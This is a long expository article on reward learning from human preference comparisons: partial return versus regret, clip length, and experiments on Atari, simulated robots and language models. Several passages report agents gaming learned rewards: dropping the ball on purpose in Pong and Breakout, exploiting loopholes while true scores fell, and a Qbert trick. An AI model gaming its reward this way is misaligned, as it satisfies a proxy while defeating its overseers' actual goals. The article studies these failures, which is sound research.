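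Displaying each path's partial return or regret next to it helped most. With about 40 people per group, this shifted answers significantly toward the matching formula. Researchers can't use this method in practice, because anyone who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward. Teaching people to calculate the numbers themselves also worked, with ten people per group. When people moved to a different game with different rewards, the training still had an effect for partial return but not for regret, possibly because the regret calculation had tired them.

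Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people's answers slightly but significantly toward partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift toward regret. Each group had only nine people.

The question about immediate outcomes resembles the 2017 instruction to choose the clip in which better things happen. That instruction probably brought contractors' choices closer to the formula, though this evidence suggests that wording alone has little effect. The contractors also had detailed guides for each task, which may have had a stronger effect, but nobody compared their answers with those of people without instructions.

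Training people to follow the formula also does not supply the information it leaves out. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge by partial return, the people's answers followed it more closely, but the rewards learned from those answers led to comparatively poor behavior. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the right reward from partial returns, even when the answers fit the model.

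The 2017 agents learned well, which is good evidence that the assumptions did little harm in most of those tasks. It doesn't show that the assumptions are true of people, because the researchers had chosen conditions that suited the formula. The simulated expert followed it exactly. The human judges were told to ignore the past and the future, all runs had a fixed length, and the robots' rewards depended mostly on what they were doing at each moment. In Enduro, people's departure from the formula may even have helped.

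If researchers are unsure how people judge, Marklund and Van Roy's formula may be the safer choice. They argue that it recovers a suitable reward even if people judge by partial return, because the learner can find that expectations played no part in their judgments. Assuming that people judge by partial return doesn't generally work if they look ahead, because the learner can mistake a means for the goal.

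### Restoring the same start and asking for reasons

Some recent designs change the comparison so that people's answers are easier to interpret. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Nayak, Shaik and colleagues taught a simulated off-road vehicle to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles, so the judge did not have to compare unrelated situations. Each clip showed a whole episode, so she did not have to guess how a run would end. After choosing a clip, she marked her reasons from a list that included safe clearance, a shorter path and smoothness.

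The network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons from 350 comparisons. Nayak and colleagues then added its predicted reward to an ordinary programmed reward and trained a policy on the combination. Three people compared the resulting behavior without knowing which policy had produced it. The table shows how often they preferred each version, for two settings of how much the learned reward counted:

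| What the reward model learned from | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with a penalty for large or uneven rewards | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with the same penalty | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Giving reasons along with choices helped a great deal compared with choices alone. But a penalty that kept the learned rewards small and smooth helped at least as much without extra work from the judge, and adding reasons to the penalty did not raise the score further. Reasons may therefore help by keeping the network from fitting erratic rewards to a small number of answers. Every version used matched starting conditions, so the experiment could not measure how much the matching contributed.

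Nayak and colleagues still score a clip by summing its rewards and predict the choice with the Bradley–Terry formula, but they discount the rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. By the 23rd step, a reward counts for about a tenth as much as it would at the start. This is an odd way to model someone who has watched a whole episode, since she may care most about how it ended.

Freeform Preference Learning lets the judge name the criteria, such as speed or carefulness, because the researchers found that a single overall verdict was often ambiguous. For example, one robot might pick up toast with its bare gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses a spatula but drops the toast. The reward model still adds up scores over time, but each score can depend on everything the robot has done so far, so the model does not assume that earlier events are irrelevant.

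On four real robot tasks, the method beat the next best alternative by an average of 38 percentage points. Its advantage over single verdicts was less certain in one simulated object-rearranging task when both methods used the same number of judgments. The success rates were 84% and 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

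## How people judge clips when tested

The 2017 formula assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it and give every step equal weight. Several experiments, mostly using short paths on a simple grid, have tested whether people consider anything outside the clip. There is much less evidence on whether they weight every step equally.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

The main experiment in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* had workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judge the driving of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some squares held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost another $1. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the trip.

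The researchers taught participants these amounts and told them the aim was to make as much money as possible. Participants then practiced driving the van, including two trips on the map used for the test. Next, they saw pairs of three-move paths and answered "left," "right," "same" or "can't tell." Each person judged 40 to 50 pairs.

Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 for their answers to a comprehension test. They excluded another 35 who at least once preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. This left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

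There are nearly 30 million possible pairs of three-move paths on this map. The researchers deliberately chose many pairs for which partial return and regret predict different choices. They fitted one scaling factor to each formula and measured its cross-entropy loss on answers they had kept out of the fitting. The last column converts the loss into the probability that the formula typically gave to a person's actual answer:

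| Formula | Mean loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start, partial return and end | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. The difference per answer is small, but across all 1,812 answers, the data are more than 10³⁶ times as probable under regret as under partial return. That figure exaggerates the evidence because it treats the answers as independent, when only 50 people gave them.

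None of the formulas predicted individual answers well. Some of the loss is unavoidable because a "same" answer adds at least 0.693 whatever the formula predicts. Including many pairs on which the formulas disagree makes the test more sensitive, but the gap between the formulas would probably be smaller for pairs chosen at random.

The researchers also tried adding a constant chance of a random answer, which Christiano and colleagues had set at 10% in 2017. This did not improve any formula's predictions. The result is weak evidence against the 2017 assumption, though, because the researchers had already excluded everyone who made the most obvious kind of careless mistake.

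### Credit for where a path starts and ends

The last row of the table shows which parts of a path people took into account. Its formula scores a path by a weighted sum of the path's partial return, the best return available from where it ends and the best return available from where it starts. Partial return and regret are special cases, and so is Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return if the person expects the best possible driving after the path ends.

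| Formula | Weight on start | Weight on partial return | Weight on end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fit to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the van's prospects at the end of a path almost as much weight as the money it made along the way. They also took into account where it had started, but only about half as much as regret requires. The best fit is therefore about midway between regret and bootstrapped return, and far from partial return.

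We can apply the fitted weights to the three earlier clips of an agent trying to reach a goal. The agent goes from 4 steps away to 1 in clip A, from 7 to 10 in clip B, and from 10 to 7 in clip C. The fitted formula predicts that people would choose A over B about 91% of the time and A over C about 70% of the time. The second figure lies between the 50% that regret predicts and the 99.8% that bootstrapped return predicts. These figures are only illustrative because the weights come from a different task.

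The researchers also compared pairs with the same difference in partial return, so partial return could not explain why people's choices varied. In the two groups of pairs large enough to test, people were more likely to choose the path that improved the van's prospects more, with correlations of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that people considered more than what happened within each path.

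The task may have made looking ahead unusually easy, because participants had already driven on the same map and knew where the destination was and what it was worth. Someone watching a second and a half of an unfamiliar robot knows much less about what will follow. However, the researchers designed the map so that the best route was hard to work out from most squares, which should have made it harder for people to judge by regret. Teaching people the dollar amounts should also have made it easier to add up the money in three moves, but they did not simply do that.

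### Policies learned from the same answers

To test whether predicting choices better leads to better behavior, the researchers divided the 1,812 answers into sets of various sizes and learned a reward from each set, once with each formula. They scored the resulting driving on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is the best possible.

With sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret formula more often led to nearly optimal driving (a score above 0.9). With about 180 answers or more, both formulas always reached that level, though regret usually scored slightly higher. The main benefit of the regret formula in this task was therefore that it needed fewer answers.

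The researchers also tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps. Regret did at least as well as partial return, and with some set sizes partial return failed to produce nearly optimal driving about twice as often as regret did.

The difference was much larger with only the first batch of 1,437 answers, where partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, and regret scored 0.999. The researchers had collected a second batch specifically to help the partial return formula. Partial return's score fell back to −12.7 when they removed just the pairs containing paths that ended early. The low score therefore comes from the unknown constant in the rewards and is not further evidence about how people judge.

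### Why the wrong formula can still work

If people look beyond the clip, it is surprising that so many systems have worked while assuming they don't. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers an explanation by examining what a system learns if people judge by regret but the system assumes they judge by partial return.

Regret adds up how much worse each action in a clip was than the best one available. Researchers call that number, with its sign reversed, the action's *optimal advantage*:

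A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The 2017 training program fits a number to each step of a clip so that the clips' totals predict people's choices. If people judge by regret, these numbers are advantages, but the program passes them to the reinforcement learning algorithm as if they were rewards.

In a goal-reaching task, every step has a true reward of −1, but a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2.

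The agent still learns the right behavior. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage, so the highest total an agent can collect is 0, which it reaches only by always choosing a best action. The policies that are optimal for the true reward are therefore also optimal for the advantages, however heavily the agent discounts later rewards.

Advantages can even be easier to learn from than the true reward. The advantage penalizes every mistake immediately, while the true reward doesn't immediately show the agent whether a step was in the right direction. In simulations on 100 small grids, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward. This may partly explain why human answers worked well in Enduro.

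A real learner only estimates the advantages, so the unknown constant again causes problems. Suppose it adds 1.5 to every estimate, so a step toward the goal is worth 1.5 and a step away is worth −0.5. The agent can then gain 1 point per round trip by going back and forth, so it never finishes. If the constant is only 0.5, the steps are worth 0.5 and −1.5. Each round trip then loses 1 point, and the agent goes straight to the goal.

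More generally, an agent that does not discount later rewards will avoid finishing if any loop has a positive total, and will finish if every loop has a negative total. The researchers tested this by comparing agents that treated the estimates as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest estimate. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grids, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75.

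Taking the action with the highest estimate avoids the problem of the constant and requires no further reinforcement learning, but it depends on people judging by regret. If they judge by partial return, the estimates are ordinary rewards, and an agent that always takes the largest one ignores later rewards. Treating the estimates as rewards is a reasonable hedge because it can work in either case.

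The explanation is convincing for a judge who follows regret, but the experiments used simulated judges programmed to follow it, and the simulations of faster learning relied on 100,000 error-free answers. The step-by-step numbers add up to a clip's regret only because the start and end of the clip count equally. The people who judged the van, however, gave the start about half as much weight as the end. When clips begin in different places, no set of numbers for single steps can reproduce that weighting exactly, so the proof applies to people only approximately.

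### What people thought of the rules they learned

Hatgis-Kessell, who helped run the delivery study, later led the experiments on teaching people to judge by a chosen formula. Those experiments also provide evidence about how people judge without training.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained one group to choose the path with the higher score so far and another to choose the path with the higher possible final score. Each person first judged six pairs of paths as they liked. The researchers then explained the group's rule with a worked example, gave feedback on six more pairs, warned against judging by the other rule, and gave feedback on another six. After this training, each person judged 50 new pairs.

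Afterward, participants rated how often they had agreed with the rule, from 1 for never to 7 for always. The average was 4.2 for the rule based on the score so far (partial return) and 6.3 for the rule based on the possible final score. When other groups learned a rule in the delivery game and applied it to a space game, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6. People could follow the partial return rule, but many evidently thought it often picked the wrong path. The contractors of 2017, who had to ignore everything outside the clip, may have felt the same about their instructions.

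The people who learned neither rule provide stronger evidence, because it comes from their choices. In the space game, their answers fit the regret formula better than the answers of people trained in partial return fit the partial return formula, even though the training did move people toward partial return.

These results support the broader conclusion that people consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends, but they do not show that people judge by regret specifically. Both paths in a pair always began in the same place, and the games involved no chance. Under those conditions, regret and bootstrapped return favor the same path if the person expects the best possible play afterward.

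Self-ratings support the idea that fatigue kept the regret training from carrying over to the space game. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at applying the rule than people trained in partial return did. Even so, the rewards learned from their answers led to nearly optimal behavior more often than those learned from untrained people's answers. The usefulness of answers evidently depends on more than how closely they fit a formula, although with ten people per group, differences between the groups' answers could also have contributed to this result.

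Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried to separate the quality of a decision from luck. They added tunnels to the delivery map that sent the van to another tunnel at random, and asked groups of ten people differently worded questions. The question about better decision-making again produced no significant shift toward regret. Another group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, including by luck. Unexpectedly, their answers shifted significantly toward regret. This could be due to chance, since there were several groups and formulas to compare, but it suggests that researchers cannot easily predict how a change of wording will affect people's answers.

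In all these experiments, the researchers used small grids and taught people the reward before asking for their judgments, so that they had a correct answer to compare with the learned reward. But the experiments don't show how people judge a behavior when they have only a rough idea of what they want, which is the situation these methods are meant for.

### Giving some moments more weight

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, questioned the assumption that every step in a clip counts equally. They suspected that a person's verdict depends heavily on a few striking moments. They also allowed the reward for a step to depend on what had happened earlier in the clip. In their formula, the score of a clip is

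S = Σ wₜ · rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and wₜ is the weight of that step. The formula for predicting the choice is otherwise the same as in 2017.

Both numbers come from a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. The network calculates the reward for a step from that step and the ones before it. It calculates the weights from the whole clip, so later events can change how important a step is. The weights add up to 1, which makes the score a weighted average. If the robot falls over, for example, the network can give that moment most of the weight.

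Kim and colleagues themselves compared pairs of three-second clips, each 100 steps long, from existing recordings of simulated robots. They gave between 100 and 1,000 answers for each set of recordings. The tasks were guiding a four-legged robot through a maze, making one-legged and two-legged robots run, and moving objects with a robot arm. They then trained agents on the learned rewards, without using the weights.

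They compared their method with the 2017 formula and with a memory network designed by Early and colleagues, which can use earlier steps but weights all steps equally. They also repeated the experiment with a simulated judge who added up the true rewards. The table gives average scores over eight training runs. For the mazes and running tasks, 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert behavior. For the arm, the figures are success rates.

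| Task | Judge | 2017 formula | Memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Mazes | Program | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Running | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Running | Program | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm | Program | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

With human answers, the method more than doubled the 2017 formula's score in the mazes, and came fairly close to the 58.8 that agents achieved with the true reward. Its advantage there was almost as large when the judge was a program that weighted every step equally. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something else, such as the network's use of earlier steps, rather than from people weighting moments unequally.

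The running tasks fit the idea about people better, because there the method clearly beat the 2017 formula with human answers but not with simulated ones. However, one of the four sets of running data accounts for most of that difference, and the 2017 formula's results on that set varied widely when the experiment was repeated. Kim and colleagues did not test their network with equal weights, which would have been the most direct way to measure what the weights contributed.

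In two example clips from a maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned toward the goal and when it flipped over. A person might plausibly notice both moments, but the judges had written instructions to mark down a robot that had fallen, even if it was closer to the goal than the other one. The high weight on the flip may reflect this rule more than a natural habit of attention. The judges also knew the purpose of the research, unlike the 2017 contractors.

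There is better evidence that a reward sometimes has to depend on earlier steps. A one-legged robot learned to do a double backflip in a single jump from 300 human answers, but it failed when the reward was based only on the current state and action. This is because the robot can be in the same position during its first and second rotations, and only the earlier steps show which one it is on.

### Cold water and pleasant films

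Kim and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the idea that people are especially sensitive to certain moments. The best-known evidence is an experiment in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993). Thirty-two people held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for a minute. In another trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one.

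Someone who added up the discomfort would choose the shorter trial, since the longer one contained all of the same pain plus more. The *peak-end rule* explains the preference for the longer one. It says that people remember an experience roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its end. Suppose the discomfort is 8 out of 10 throughout the first minute and falls to 5 by the end of the extra 30 seconds. People would then remember the shorter trial as an 8 and the longer one as a 6.5.

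The rule leaves out how long the experience lasted, which is called *duration neglect*. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people pleasant and unpleasant films of different lengths. The viewers reported their feelings continuously, then rated each film as a whole. A film's length had little effect on its overall rating, while the feelings reported at a few moments predicted it well.

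If people judged robot clips this way, adding up equally weighted rewards would be the wrong model. The Preference Transformer formula could represent the peak-end rule by giving half the weight to the most intense moment and half to the last. But these experiments are weak evidence about how people judge robot clips, because the participants, including those who watched films, rated their own feelings. A person judging a robot evaluates its behavior, usually with a goal or written instructions in mind.

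Duration neglect also cannot affect a normal comparison, because both clips are the same length. The peak-end rule could, but none of the experiments on grids or robots tested it. The heavy weight that people gave to the end of the van's path is a different effect, because it reflected how much money the van could still make from its final position, not how good or bad the last move was.

Comparing short clips also relies less on memory. The cold-water trials lasted 60 or 90 seconds, and people chose between them afterward, whereas each clip lasts only a second or two. If the peak-end rule applies to judgments of robots at all, it is probably a greater problem for the earlier methods' long demonstrations, particularly when the user had to compare a new run with her memory of the best one so far.

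## Behavior that a short clip cannot show

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, picks up divers, and has to surface for air. Suppose one 1.7-second clip shows the submarine hitting two fish while almost out of air, and another shows it heading for the surface and hitting nothing. The contractors in 2017 had to pick the clip in which better things happened and count only what they saw, so they should have picked the first, even though the second submarine may do much better over the whole game.

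### Air, rallies, cups and floors

Besides delayed consequences, such as the submarine running out of air, a short clip may not show whether the agent finishes its task. In the 2017 experiments, when the researchers asked all their questions before training instead of during it, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The timing of the questions caused this, not the length of the clips. But a judge could easily miss the problem in a clip of under two seconds, because a player who returns the ball looks competent.

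Short clips can also fail to show whether behavior is consistent over time. Suppose a household robot puts away ten cups, and its owner wants them all on the same shelf but doesn't care which one. If she compares a clip of one cup going on the top shelf with a clip of another going on the bottom shelf, she will rate the two clips equally.

Some qualities belong only to the whole run, such as whether a robot mops every part of a floor exactly once. If the floor dries quickly, a clip of the robot mopping a tile for the first time looks the same as a clip of it mopping that tile again.

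### Missing information and missing memory

A longer video would give the mopping robot's owner the information she lacks. But even if she watches whole runs, a reward for single steps may not capture what she wants.

Suppose the floor has ten tiles, and the reward for each step depends only on which tile the robot mops. Let a be the total reward for mopping tiles 1 to 5 once each, and b the total for tiles 6 to 10. The owner compares three runs of ten steps:

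| Run | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Every tile once | a + b |
| Tiles 1 to 5 twice each | 2a |
| Tiles 6 to 10 twice each | 2b |

She prefers the first run to both of the others. Preferring it to the second requires b to be greater than a, and preferring it to the third requires a to be greater than b. No rewards satisfy both. If the state also records which tiles the robot has already mopped, a reward of 1 for each new tile and 0 for any other fits her preferences, giving totals of 10, 5 and 5.

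The cup example leads to the same contradiction, but it may do less harm there. If the learned reward is even slightly higher for one shelf, a robot that maximizes it will put every cup there.

The four examples differ in which of the two problems they have:

| Quality | Can a judge see it in a clip? | Can a reward for single steps express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surfacing before the air runs out | Yes, if the clip shows the air gauge and she thinks ahead | Yes, if the reward model's input includes the gauge |
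| Winning the rally | Only if the clip includes the end of the rally | Yes, with a reward for scoring |
| Using one shelf for all the cups | Only if the earlier cups are in view | Only if the input shows where the earlier cups went |
| Mopping each tile once | Only if mopped tiles look different | Only if the input shows which tiles the robot has mopped |

Showing the judge whole runs does not solve the problem in the last column. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Novoseller, Sui and colleagues had a judge compare complete trajectories, but they assumed that a trajectory's utility is the sum of its steps' utilities. Their program counts how often each action occurs in each state and estimates the utility of each occurrence. It could not learn the mopping preference unless the state recorded which tiles had been mopped.

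Conversely, a reward model with a memory, like those of Early et al. and Kim et al., can represent the preference but cannot learn it from clips that don't show the judge the relevant behavior. Some theoretical work avoids rewards for single steps. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes an algorithm that compares full trajectories and learns a weighted sum of features of the whole trajectory. The algorithm has a proven limit on how much return the agent loses while learning. This approach is close to the linear utilities of 2011, and somebody still has to supply a feature such as "number of tiles mopped at least once."

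### The submarine that never came up for air

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) kept the 25-step clips used in 2017 but added demonstrations by an expert player. The agent first learned to imitate the expert and then trained on a reward learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. In most of the experiments, a program compared the clips using the game's score.

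The Seaquest agents never learned to surface. With 6,800 simulated answers and extra comparisons generated from the demonstrations, the agent averaged 500 points. The same learning algorithm averaged 12,400 when trained on the game's own score, and the expert averaged about 74,000.

Ibarz and colleagues give two reasons, other than the short clips, why the agent fails to surface. First, they hid the end of each game from the agent, as the 2017 researchers had done, and replaced it with a small penalty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the submarine has enough air for a minute and scores one point every two seconds while it is shooting. If it spends the last ten seconds surfacing, it scores 25 points in that minute. If it keeps shooting, it scores 30, runs out of air and starts a new game with a full tank. Unless the penalty is more than 5 points, the agent does better by never surfacing.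 In the real game, a player who runs out of air can't score any more points.

Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. Removing episode endings had made this harmless, but in Seaquest it also removed most of the disadvantage of dying.

The second reason is that the answers did not show how much more bringing a full load of divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies. A consistent judge reveals only the order of rewards, so the learner can work out the size of a large reward only if it happens to get comparisons with rewards in between. Longer clips might have helped here, because the judge could have compared one trip to the surface with a long spell of shooting, but they would not have restored the penalty for dying.

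### Leaving the planning to the agent

The main reply to worries about short clips is that the judge only has to recognize a bad event when a clip shows it, such as the submarine running out of air. She doesn't have to see it coming or plan how to avoid it. The reinforcement learning algorithm adds up the learned reward over a much longer stretch of play, so it can learn that surfacing prevents the loss. Similarly, if the mountain car gets a reward for reaching the hilltop, the algorithm can learn to back it up first without any instruction to do so.

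The Atari experiments partly support this reply. Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true score over 25 and 1,000 steps. In Qbert, a reward model trained on human answers often failed to distinguish between covering one tile and covering two over 25 steps, but its totals over 1,000 steps tracked the score well. Many small errors in judging clips can therefore matter little over longer stretches of play.

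One limit of this reply, however, is that the agents heavily discounted later rewards. They used a discount factor of 0.99 and took about 15 steps per second, so a reward ten seconds away counted for 22% of its value and one thirty seconds away for about 1%. Such an agent has little incentive to give up points now for air it will need half a minute later.

The important events also have to appear in the clips. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, rewards are so rare that both clips in a pair often contain none, and the simulated judge rates them equal. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in either game. Longer clips alone would probably not have solved this, because part of the problem is that an untrained agent rarely reaches a reward.

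Planning can also make things worse if the judge rewards a means instead of the goal. In Pong and Breakout, the human judges gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, which is a reasonable way to compare two clips in which nobody scores. But the resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball on purpose and get an easy hit when play restarted. The agent had planned over a longer period than the judges saw and found this way to get more reward.

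A learned reward can match the score well over long periods and still be unsafe to maximize. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes, and their true scores fell while the predicted reward rose. The researchers say some of these loopholes are possible because the predicted reward is inaccurately timed over short intervals. When new clips kept coming in during training, the judge could mark down such behavior soon after it appeared. The case for clips therefore depends on collecting new judgments throughout training, as well as on the agent's ability to plan.

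### Ranking whole games and training on snippets

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which starts with a ranking of whole demonstrations but trains its reward model on snippets cut from them.

For each Atari game, the researchers recorded 12 complete games by an agent at different stages of training and ranked them by score, which gave 66 pairs of games. A program then cut 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long, and labeled the snippet from the higher-scoring game as the better one, without anyone judging the snippets themselves. The snippet from the higher-scoring game always started at the same point as the other snippet or later, which encouraged the reward model to give higher rewards as a game progressed.

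This way of labeling works best when a good run is good throughout. In the running task HalfCheetah, for example, a faster robot is faster in almost every snippet. Learning from only the nine worst runs, T-REX produced a robot that traveled 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 for the best of the nine. But if two 1,000-step runs differed only in one 50-step stretch, only about one in ten 50-step snippets would overlap it, and the rest would get a label based on a difference they don't show. This is the credit assignment problem that multiple-instance learning tries to solve.

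In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on snippets scored no points. Brown and colleagues then used 2,000 pairs of whole games, keeping only every third to sixth frame to shorten them, and the agent scored 587, compared with 84 for the best demonstration.

Short clips of Enduro can evidently teach an agent to race if their labels describe what happens in them. The agents of Ibarz and colleagues scored 1,600 in the game, without demonstrations, from clips of only 25 steps. Their simulated judge scored the clips themselves, whereas T-REX labeled each snippet according to a judgment of the whole game it came from.

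Comparing the two projects game by game gives a mixed picture:

| Game | Clips of 25 steps, 6,800 simulated answers, no demonstrations | 12 whole games ranked by score (T-REX) | 12 whole games ranked by people (T-REX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,000 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 100 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 19 | −2 | −13 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
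| Seaquest | 1,000 | 747 | 655 |

Neither short clips nor whole trajectories gave better results in every game, and the projects also used different reinforcement learning algorithms. The high Qbert scores came in large part from a trick the agent discovered, which was to repeatedly get an enemy to jump off the edge. In Pong, the reward learned from whole games favored long games that neither side clearly won, so ranking whole games did not ensure that the agent tried to win them.

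In Seaquest, again, the judge had information that the reward model lacked. The score of a complete game reflects whether the submarine ran out of air, but Brown and colleagues blacked out the air gauge and the number of divers in the reward model's input. The learned reward therefore could not depend on the gauge, however good the ranking was.

The last column of the table comes from workers on Mechanical Turk, who watched the demonstrations in pairs and chose the better performance. The majority of six answers decided each pair, and it matched the true scores between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game, with Enduro the lowest. Ibarz and colleagues put the error rate of their human judges on short clips at 5% to 10%. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the pairs differed and some of the Mechanical Turk workers may have clicked at random. Still, they are a reason not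 to assume that someone who sees a whole run will judge it correctly.

### A judge who forgets the beginning

By 2021, there were enough methods for learning from clips that researchers wanted a standard test. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced one with simulated judges, each with a different flaw. The "myopic" judge gives each step in a clip 10% less weight than the next, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

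The two walking tasks used clips of 50 steps and budgets of 500 to 2,000 answers, while the two robot-arm tasks used clips of 25 steps and budgets of 10,000 to 20,000 answers. Lee and colleagues found that wrong answers often led to poor performance, whether the judge made a mistake 10% of the time or chose randomly with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. They did not name short-sightedness as a major problem.

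That is only mildly reassuring about short clips, because the myopic judge forgets what happened early in a clip, while the submarine's judge overlooks what will happen after it. Lee and colleagues also chose tasks in which the reward at each step already indicates how well the agent is doing, so a judge can neglect most of a walking clip and still see how well the robot walks. They left tasks with rare rewards to future work.

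### Segment length in recent experiments

Recent experiments vary the unit of comparison more directly, though still with simulated answers. Assmus and colleagues compared segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps with whole runs, and also varied the length of the runs. For a swimming robot, the segment method improved as the runs got longer, while all three whole-run methods got worse. For the four-legged Ant, one of the whole-run methods also improved. The disadvantage of judging whole runs therefore depends on the task as well as on their length.

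The simulated judge counted the rewards that followed each segment, so it could not miss a delayed consequence. With runs of 1,000 steps, it compared 900 pairs of 50-step segments for each update of the policy, which contain as many steps as 45 pairs of whole runs. It judged each pair 50 times, and there were 100 updates, so it gave 4.5 million answers in total. The results show that short segments can be an efficient way to divide up a long run when the judge can answer millions of questions and take later rewards into account.

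*PAWS* deals with credit assignment on the learner's side. To improve the policy, it gives every action in a segment a weight based on the segment's total, rather than using the estimates for single steps individually. An action therefore gets credit for what followed it, but only up to the end of the segment. This may help explain why the method succeeded less often when it used shorter pieces of the segments. The researchers instead emphasize that a network trained to rank segments is less reliable on single steps.

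The clearest recent evidence about finishing a task comes from the robot experiment in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, where labels for whole runs worked much better than labels for segments. Together with the results for simulated runners and swimmers, this suggests that the best unit to label depends on the kind of quality being judged. Segments work well for speed, which is visible at every moment, but are riskier when an agent can do well at every stage and still not finish the task.

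### Whole responses from language models

Preference training of language models usually goes back to comparing whole trajectories. A person or another model compares two complete responses to the same prompt, and Assmus and colleagues note that this work generally assumes the choice depends on each response's total reward. As in the methods of 2011, the judge sees how the attempt turned out, and can notice that an argument never reaches its conclusion or that the last paragraph contradicts the first. But the learner again has to infer which parts of the response led to the judgment, and longer responses take longer to judge.

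Assmus and colleagues also tested smaller units on a language model with 6 billion parameters, which they trained to write less toxic text. The preferences came from a toxicity classifier, which compared either whole continuations of a prompt or single sentences from them. As the continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the two methods that compared whole continuations reduced toxicity more slowly, while the sentence method reduced it faster. But toxicity is an easy case for short units, since an insult is usually recognizable within a sentence, whereas a contradiction between two sentences can't be seen in either one alone.

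A single response is only a segment of a long conversation, and one that looks helpful may lead to trouble several turns later. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, gives such multi-turn interactions as one reason to learn from comparisons of whole trajectories. Their method starts with existing comparisons, which may come from a rater of limited competence, and then collects new ones to find the best policy. It did better than existing methods in simulations and on image generation.
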